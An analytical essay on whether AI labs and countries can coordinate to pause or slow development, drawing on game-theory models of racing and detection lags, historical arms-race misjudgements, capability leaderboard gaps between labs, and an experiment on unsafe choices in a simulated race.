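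As the detection lag gets shorter, the prize shrinks roughly in proportion, while the loss from waiting stays the same. Halving a short lag therefore roughly halves the time firms are willing to hold out. As the lag approaches zero, so does the overshoot, and the firms stop at the threshold as they would with instant news.

Fudenberg and Koh also prove an upper limit on the average overshoot in any equilibrium. In the example, their formula applies only when *ω* is above about 18. At *ω* = 100, the limit is 0.18 time units, or 18 times the average lag. The true overshoot may be much smaller, since the limit has to cover the worst equilibrium.

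### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop once it heard the news. Fudenberg and Koh now add firms that never stop, whatever they hear. They call these firms irrational, but a lab that thought the danger was negligible would behave the same way. Each firm knows its own type and the probability *p* that its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so odds of 0.09 mean a probability of about 8 percent.

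Two firms that are willing to stop can both do so on a date that each expects the other to keep, without waiting for proof. Alternatively, one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it learns of this. Stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, unless firms can detect a stop very quickly.

With the payoffs above and *ω* at 0.5, trust falls into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What willing firms do |
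|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Race forever in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop together or race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Usually stop, and the chance of an endless race falls as trust rises |

In the low zone, a firm won't stop because it is too likely to be stopping alone. In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a willing rival to stop at the same time, but it won't stop first. Stopping together and continuing to race are both equilibria there, so the firms' expectations determine which one happens.

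In the high zone, stopping first is worth the gamble if the rival would otherwise keep racing. The firms can't both be nearly certain to race forever, because either would then do better by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of an endless race between two willing firms is at most the square of the ratio of the zone's lower boundary to the actual odds. The boundary here is odds of 0.21, so the chance is at most 4.4 percent at even odds and at most 25 percent at odds of 0.42.

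These firms tolerate far more distrust than the governments in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race. Every willing firm here has the same payoffs, so fear can't spread from the most nervous players to the rest. The firms also gain so much more from a joint stop than from a race that a small chance of a joint stop is attractive.

The zones describe only what willing firms do. If either firm never stops, the danger continues until a disaster happens. When each firm has an even chance of being willing, three-quarters of pairs include at least one that never stops. So in this model, high trust can't substitute for finding the labs that would refuse to slow down and changing their incentives.

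### How faster news can first make stopping harder

Better detection helps a firm that stops first, because its rival finds out sooner. But it also gives a firm a reason not to stop on an agreed date. The firm could instead keep racing until it learns that its rival has stopped, and then stop too. If it learns this quickly, waiting has little downside and protects the firm against a rival that never stops.

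The payoffs below are for a firm that puts the probability of a willing rival at 0.09. The first two columns assume that a willing rival stops on the agreed date, and the last two assume that it races until it hears news.

| Detection rate *ω* | Stop on the agreed date | Race until news arrives | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
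| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At *ω* = 0.3, a firm does best by keeping to the agreed date. At 0.5, it does slightly better by waiting for news that its rival has stopped. A willing rival reasons the same way, so each waits for the other and the agreement fails. Stopping first still isn't worthwhile, so both keep racing. By *ω* = 2, news arrives fast enough that stopping first is better than racing forever.

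Fudenberg and Koh find the first change near *ω* = 0.43 and the second near 1.79. Between these values, every equilibrium is an endless race, even though information is better than at 0.3. Just above 1.79, the improvement is modest. At *ω* = 2, the proof still allows two willing firms to race forever up to 90 percent of the time.

Odds of 0.09 are extreme. Both firms would be willing to stop in fewer than 1 percent of pairs, so the outcome changes for very few. But the same effect can appear when trust is much higher. If the discount rate is raised to 1 and *α* to 0.8, and each firm is 75 percent sure that the other is willing to stop, the paper's formulas make stopping together possible only when *ω* is below 1.25 and stopping first worthwhile only when *ω* is above 3.2. Cutting the average detection lag from 1 time unit to 0.4 would then remove the only way to stop, and stopping first would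 not become worthwhile until the lag fell to about 0.3.

A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if labs were relying on a shared date. The harm isn't certain, because racing forever was already possible. The harm also depends on each lab facing no penalty for missing the date beyond the longer race itself, since a further penalty would make waiting less attractive.

### How long labs can keep their models hidden

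Labs can hide a burst of speed as well as a stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, *L*, between developing a model and releasing it, and a firm can't see its rival's models until they are released. As before, firms pace by advancing at the speed of safety progress, *g*.

Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival doesn't notice for *L* units of time. When the first of the faster models comes out, the rival starts racing too, but neither firm can go faster than full speed, so the cheat permanently keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). A longer delay makes this lead larger and cheating more tempting.

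In the middle range of hazard, pacing is an equilibrium only if *L* is no longer than a cutoff, *L*\*. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has raced, and then races forever. At *L*\*, the value of the secret lead equals the loss from the dangerous race that follows.

For a constant hazard rate *λ*, the paper's formula for the payoff from cheating simplifies to

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − e^(−*aL*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*),

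where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. Pacing is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, that is 0.4, and *L*\* is the delay at which cheating is also worth 0.4. The paper doesn't work out *L*\* for these numbers. The values below come from applying its formula.

| Hazard rate | Longest delay that allows pacing, *L*\* | Chance of disaster from racing that long |
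|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 42% |
| 1 or more | Any delay | – |

At a hazard rate of 0.9, a delay of 0.61 lets a firm that cheats build a lead of about 0.3. Its profit in the race that follows is 36 percent higher than if the firms were level, which is just enough to make up for the danger. At a hazard rate of 0.6, racing is less dangerous, so a profit advantage of only about 4 percent is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Firms then keep pacing only if they reveal their models almost immediately.

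Hidden models matter only in this middle range of hazard. When the hazard is low, firms race anyway. When it is high, a firm wouldn't cheat even if its rival never found out, because the extra profit isn't worth the danger.

A short delay also doesn't guarantee pacing, because racing is an equilibrium at every delay, even when the hazard is high. If two evenly matched firms are racing and one slows down, it falls behind without reducing the risk, because the other still sets the frontier. The firms need a way to start pacing together, as well as a way to detect cheating afterwards.

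In this model, faster observation never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it can make stopping harder. Neither firm doubts that the other has the same interest in avoiding disaster, and each can speed up again if the other cheats. Seeing a rival's models sooner lets a firm retaliate sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay in observing each other by letting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access, report on their internal progress.

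This result makes it harder to separate whether a rival has sped up from how advanced it is, because a firm learns both by seeing how capable the rival's models are. A lab that learned its rival's exact capabilities might also learn that the two were close, which, in some theoretical models of races, gives labs a reason to cut safety. Labs might avoid this by having an evaluator confirm only that they are keeping to an agreed pace.

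### Where the models differ from real labs

Both papers describe two firms with the same payoffs, the same top speed and exact knowledge of the danger, conditions that real labs don't meet.

Firms in the models also get unusually reliable information about their rivals. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* never gets a false report that its rival has stopped, and a firm in the deployment model measures a released system's capability perfectly. Real labs can mislead one another, and even specialists have trouble measuring what the latest AI systems can do. In the deployment model, both firms also start out knowing that neither has a secret lead. Two real labs that wanted to begin pacing would first have to establish this, so they would again face uncertainty about each other's positions.

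The deployment model also assumes that a system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But a lab can benefit from an unreleased system by using it to speed up research, and an accident inside the lab could also happen before release.

Firms in the first paper stop permanently, whereas Anthropic's planned delay is temporary. Fudenberg and Koh warn that their threshold no longer applies if firms can resume. Firms might then race past it because their rivals threaten to start again. But the threat of a renewed race could also lead them to stop before the threshold, as similar threats do in the second paper.

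The assumption that danger ends when development stops also matters. If a dangerous system, once built, leaves a permanent risk of disaster, stopping prevents only the additional risk from going further. In the market example, where the hazard rises by about half in every time unit, two firms that are level with each other would then never find it worthwhile to stop. Greater danger would even encourage them to continue, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have less future profit to protect.

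Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that a firm that stops could embolden its rivals if the danger depended on every advanced firm and not just the leader. The remaining firms would face less risk and might continue for longer.

The time units in the two papers can't be read as months. If a unit in the first example were a year, the cutoff would be an average lag of 15 years, but racing would also carry a 63 percent chance of disaster every year. The example's numbers also violate one of the paper's conditions, that *r* be larger than *α* − *β*, although the payoffs used above stay finite without it. The values of *L*\* aren't reliable estimates for real labs either, but they show how quickly the acceptable delay shrinks as the danger falls.

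### Unequal rivals and a deadline in months

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two unequal countries. The follower starts six months behind. Most of its early progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and there is less left to learn as it catches up. It would therefore need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely.

Each country in a pause pays to monitor the other for secret advances. Monitoring deters cheating only if a country can still respond once it detects an advance, so the less time it has to respond, the more monitoring it needs. The pause can hold if neither country spends more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this requires that countries have at least 6.89 months to respond.

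The response time shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey the rules, because they keep installing chips. A follower that decided to cheat would then have more compute and could catch up faster. After 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months instead of 12. The response time falls below the minimum after 18.9 months, and from then on voluntary cooperation can't be sustained in the example.

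| Conditions | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

Gan stresses that the numbers illustrate a scenario and don't estimate what any country can do. The payoffs are assumed, as is the leader's response time, which is fixed at 12 months. Racing remains an equilibrium throughout. Still, the model points to a problem that the other two papers don't address. A monitoring system that is good enough at the start of a pause may not be good enough later. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the proposal that prompted Gan's paper, calls for a five-year pause.

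In this model, the labs' positions determine how fast detection has to be. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the leads between American labs are as short as Amodei thinks, their situation may be closer to that case than to the main example.

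## How well rivals have judged one another

Historians can check how wrong governments were about their rivals in some past arms races, because the archives now hold both sides' records. AI labs' records are still closed, so the evidence about how well they judge each other comes from times when one lab plainly surprised another and from outsiders' measurements of their models.

### The German atomic bomb

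In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that physicists might soon be able to build a very powerful bomb, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and many of the scientists who later built the American bomb had fled Europe and knew how good their former colleagues were.

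But Germany had largely given up on a bomb by the end of 1942. Army officials decided early that year that it would come too late to affect the war. When the physicist Werner Heisenberg met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June, he asked for far less than a bomb would need. German scientists carried on with a small reactor project but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did in December 1942.

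The Americans learned most of this from the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg and seized the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, wrote in his 1947 book *Alsos* that the papers convinced him Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. By then the United States had been racing for about two years against a country that had mostly stopped trying to build a bomb.

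The discovery did not slow the Manhattan Project. Its scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left around the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone followed him. Goudsmit recalled telling a War Department colleague that America would not have to use its bomb now. The colleague answered that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

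Fear of Germany had started the race, but by late 1944 the project no longer depended on it. The United States was still fighting Japan and had already built most of the huge factories needed for the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking over in 1942 he had regarded Russia as the enemy. The Alsos papers might have made more difference if they had turned up in 1942, before the factories existed.

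The Allies overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, while the German physicists wrongly thought they were ahead of the Allies. British intelligence was holding ten of these physicists in a country house fitted with hidden microphones when the news of Hiroshima arrived. The transcripts show that Heisenberg at first refused to believe it.

### The missile gap

The American estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 missed by a wider margin. These are the figures for intercontinental missiles that US intelligence agencies gave the president, with the number that Emery-Xu and colleagues give in their account of the episode:

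| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later figure for 1961 | 4 |

Satellite photographs helped correct American overestimates of the Soviet missile force. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 flights combined. Before that, analysts had reasoned mostly from what Soviet factories could produce. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model, so analysts had misjudged Soviet plans more than Soviet ability.

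The agencies also read the same evidence differently. In June 1961 the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest estimate of the Soviet missile force, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few missiles.

The American buildup nevertheless went on until 1967. Two explanations for this fit different views of why rivals race. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in a speech in September 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about *planned* Soviet forces. A satellite could show him what the Soviet Union had in 1961, but the missiles he was ordering had to match whatever it would have several years later. On this account, ignorance of Soviet intentions drove the buildup.

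The historian Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), puts more weight on domestic politics. The Air Force wanted far more missiles than McNamara did, and McNamara thought 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles was about the fewest he could defend to Congress. If Ball is right, perfect knowledge of Soviet plans might have reduced the programme without ending it.

Revealing the truth also carried a risk. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba a year later.

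After overestimating the Soviet Union's intercontinental missile force, American analysts began to underestimate it. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union built, and found that most were too low. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

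### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

In July 1949 US intelligence thought the Soviet Union might test an atomic bomb as early as mid-1950, but would most probably do so in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, and an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from it five days later. The detection was kept so secret that a CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

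The estimate went wrong partly because Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on details of the American design. Groves had also expected a uranium shortage to hold the Soviet Union back for much longer. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had told the secretary of war in September 1944 that the country's advantage might last only three or four years. Their estimate was close, since the Soviet test came four years after the first American one.

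Learning how far the Soviet Union had progressed sped up the nuclear arms race. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed, although a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, so Truman's decision did not start the race for one.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

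The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked there and in military laboratories.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program but had little idea of its scale. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a study in *Science* that traced the outbreak, which killed at least 66 people, to a plume from the plant. Western intelligence got its first detailed account of Biopreparat, the program's civilian front, about 15 years after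 it was founded, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

Soviet officials were mistaken too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was secretly keeping its own biological weapons programme, and changed his mind only when he toured the old American sites in December 1991.

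Secrecy did prevent a race in this case, because the United States saw no program to race against. But a country that cheats in secret can still have an accident, as the Soviet Union did in Sverdlovsk, harming people who lived there.

These four cases are famous because the errors in them were large, so they can't show how often rivals misjudge each other. They do suggest that correcting an error speeds up a race more readily than it slows one down. The United States sped up when it learned that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, but it did not slow down when it learned that Germany had none, or that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles. By then, factories, budgets and new enemies were keeping its weapons programs going.

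### When AI labs surprised one another

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within three weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and OpenAI had already published the main training method behind ChatGPT. According to CNBC, Google's managers told worried staff that the company had similar capabilities but more to lose if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Google had judged the technology correctly but had not foreseen how badly the public would want such a product, or that a rival would release one despite that risk. The demand also surprised OpenAI, which had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview.

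Google's alarm was still too mild in one respect, because OpenAI already had a much better model than the one behind ChatGPT. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Anyone at Google who judged OpenAI by ChatGPT in December 2022 would have underestimated what the company could already build.

The next big surprise came from DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, China, which released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, because investors doubted that AI would need so many chips. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The full version of o1 had come out only about a month before R1.

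Many people had underrated DeepSeek, and some then overcorrected. The figure that shocked investors, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of an earlier DeepSeek model, not the research that preceded it. Amodei wrote that month that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, and that the real savings were far smaller than the ratios people were quoting. He was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, so he had a reason to play down the achievement, but his estimate fits later measurements of the Chinese lag quite well.

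Nor had DeepSeek hidden the figure. It had published the $5.6 million in December 2024, a month before the market fell.

Observers can also underestimate a lab. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators took a clumsy launch as a sign that progress at the company, or across the whole field, was slowing. GPT-5 then led for 61 days on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, that is the fifth-longest lead since March 2023.

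Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own in a memo that several newspapers reported. In an earlier memo, he had specifically praised Google's work on pretraining.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well its models performed at the end of pretraining. As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the measure hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. OpenAI may have underestimated how much pretraining could still improve models until Google made those improvements.

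Google's lead was small. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.4 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time, scores 150.5. The top score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so the gap was equal to a little over two months of progress. OpenAI retook first place after 23 days with GPT-5.2 Pro. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's business less than the company had feared.

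In the cases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, much of what rivals missed was already public, but they didn't understand its significance. More disclosure may not have prevented their surprise, although Google might have learned about GPT-4 from it. These cases are also only the ones that made the news. A lab that correctly guesses its rival's next release has no reason to write a memo about it, so the record makes labs look worse at judging one another than they are.

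### How close the released models are

Since GPT-4, 17 models have taken the lead on Epoch's index, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and no later model has led for as many as 100.

A change of model isn't always a change of lab, though. OpenAI's o1-mini led from September 2024 until OpenAI's own o1 replaced it in December, and o1 led until late March 2025. OpenAI was therefore in front for more than six months without a break. The scores in Epoch AI's data show a similar pattern for the year after GPT-5:

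| Leading model | Lab | Released | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
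| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Still leading in June |

By these scores OpenAI led for all but 23 days between August 2025 and June 2026, but often by a tiny margin. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and finished 0.3 points behind it. In June, Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's confidence intervals for those last two models are about 158 to 169 and about 158 to 170, so nobody could say with any confidence which was better. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, so a lab looking at the index in February 2026 may have seen a slightly different ranking.

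The three leading American labs drew even closer together in autumn 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models are tied on Epoch's index at about 174. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for first place with a score of 65, PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The order differs on some individual tests, and in Anthropic's own results Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench by 53.9 percent to 51.4.

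Chinese labs are further back. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 was American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little closer, and many of them are Chinese. Epoch AI put their average lag between January and late May 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index.

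The lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the skill, and a single average leaves out these differences. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. On a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, the lag was about seven months.

The measured lag also depends on the index used. Z.ai released an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, it matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months before, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores 152.7, and the first American model to reach that level, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out seven months earlier.

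Both figures also omit the leaders' later progress. As yaroslavvb points out, when GLM-5.2 matched the older GPT-5.4 with a score of 51, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Labs outside the top group may look better on public tests than they are, because a developer can tune a model to problems it has seen. To judge how close a rival is, a lab can run private tests on the rival's released models. It can download a Chinese rival's models and reach an American rival's through the rival's servers. A determined lab can therefore judge released models fairly well, and its remaining errors come mostly from the difficulty of measuring any model.

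### How far ahead the unreleased models are

A lab can't run tests on a model that its rival hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2026 report by METR as evidence that labs' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. Some of these gaps become known later. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. It released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended.

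On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's log-perplexity scores back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calculates it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Labs usually treat such data as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, notes that no equivalent figures from other labs are available.

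Parekh read the values off OpenAI's chart. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scores about 0.87. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scores about 0.76, and an unreleased internal model scores about 0.73.

OpenAI's released models improved by 0.11 in about nine and a half months. At that average pace, the internal model's further 0.03 would take about eleven weeks, which is a rough estimate of its lead. The values come from a chart and the gap could easily be 0.02 or 0.04, so the lead could be from about seven to fifteen weeks.

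The estimate covers only pretraining, which thezvi considers one of the measure's obvious weaknesses because pretraining is at most half of what makes a modern model good. OpenAI's internal model may not have been through the later stages that make a model useful, so it may not yet be as capable as its score suggests. OpenAI may also have other models that aren't on the chart.

Such a gap matters to rivals mainly when labs hold their models back for different lengths of time. If every lab released its models ten weeks after finishing them, the public ranking would be out of date but correct. But suppose lab A's released models are seven weeks ahead of lab B's, and A holds its models back for ten weeks while B holds them back for twenty. Then B is really three weeks ahead. Seven weeks is the median lead on Epoch's index, and a ten-week difference in delays is quite possible, since OpenAI's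 own delays have ranged from weeks to seven months. The leading labs therefore can't reliably tell from public scores which of them is in front.

### What a lab knows about its own position

A lab needs to know how good its own models are to judge whether it is ahead of a rival. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and "frequently off target". Even the best outside evaluators have trouble. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR said its 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

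Labs also can't tell from a good score what a model will be able to do. OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared as its log-perplexity fell below 0.8, and that this wasn't obvious in advance. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A rival that learned OpenAI's exact score would know no more about those abilities than OpenAI does.

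Even the scores are disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sharp improvement in OpenAI's chart for 2026 is partly an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen data is small. thezvi doubts that the measurement explains the improvement but does not rule it out. Other labs can't settle the question by comparing the chart with their own results, since they train on different data and break text into different units. PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Microsoft's head of AI has said labs' scores are not directly comparable.

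A lab's acceleration is harder still to judge, and it matters more for where the lab will be next year. Most figures for how much AI contributes to a lab's research come from the lab itself. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation. If that is right, a rival that assumed OpenAI's models were now improving themselves would overestimate its progress next year. The rival's guess would be better if OpenAI has underestimated how much its models contributed.

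### Whether the labs are close and know it

The three leading American labs seem to be within a few months of one another, and they know it, but they don't know which of them is ahead or by how many weeks. They release flagship models within days of each other, their scores on independent indexes are nearly the same, and the one internal gap that an outsider can estimate is about eleven weeks. A secret lead of a year looks unlikely, though less so at Google, which has published nothing like OpenAI's chart and, as far as outsiders know, has not let an evaluator look around as METR did at Anthropic.

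How much that ignorance matters depends on how long a delay a lab is considering. In the six-month example, the leader takes the safety step only if it puts the chance of a close follower below about 20 percent. None of the three leading American labs could honestly believe that about the other two, so each would skip the step. Seeing the others' unreleased models would almost certainly confirm that decision, so ignorance of rivals' positions is not what stops these labs from pausing for six months.

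The median lead on Epoch's index is about seven weeks, so a lab considering a six-week pause like Anthropic's might keep first place or lose it, and it can't tell which from public scores. Learning the true gap could change its decision either way. If small leads are worth a lot, a lab that discovered it was only two weeks ahead might drop a pause it would otherwise have risked.

For longer pauses, not knowing how far behind Chinese labs are could matter. They have trailed by an average of seven months, close to the length of a six-month delay, and the gap has ranged from four months to 14. An American lab would expect to stay ahead of Chinese labs through a six-month pause if it believed the gap was 14 months, but not if it believed the gap was four. GLM-5.2 shows how easily two careful observers could disagree about the size of the gap.

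A lag of the same length may also come to matter more than it used to. Parekh estimates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell about fifteen times as fast in 2026 as in the previous three years. A rival eleven weeks behind in 2024 was missing very little pretraining progress. At the 2026 pace, eleven weeks separates GPT-6.2 Astra from a model whose abilities OpenAI is still discovering.

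## What competitors do when they fall behind or see a rival pause

A lab that learns it is behind could cut safety work to catch up, or carry on as before. If it learns that a rival has paused, it could pause too or use the time to get ahead. Game theory shows what a rational lab would do under given payoffs, but real decision-makers may not behave that way. Two experiments, a series of role-playing games and the labs' pauses in 2026 give some evidence of how they actually behave.

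### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same moment between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Each choice also earned a player some points:

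| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

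The cap changes what kind of game this is. These are the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Cap | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the 10 percent cap, players do slightly better if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At the higher caps, the table looks like an assurance game, since each player does better by matching the other's choice. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. At the 60 percent cap, one Unsafe move against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with at most a 12 percent chance of a setback. Two players could therefore stay Safe only if each expected the other to retaliate.

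Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time at the 60 and 90 percent caps. This drop was about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, contrary to what the researchers had predicted before collecting data. People's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

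The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do next. Suppose a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, that chance would rise to about 65 percent in the main analysis. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, it would rise only to about 57 percent, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from reckless players being paired by chance.

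### Whether falling behind made people reckless

The paper has weak evidence for the claim in its title that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, each step behind instead lowered a 50 percent chance to about 46 percent. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance.

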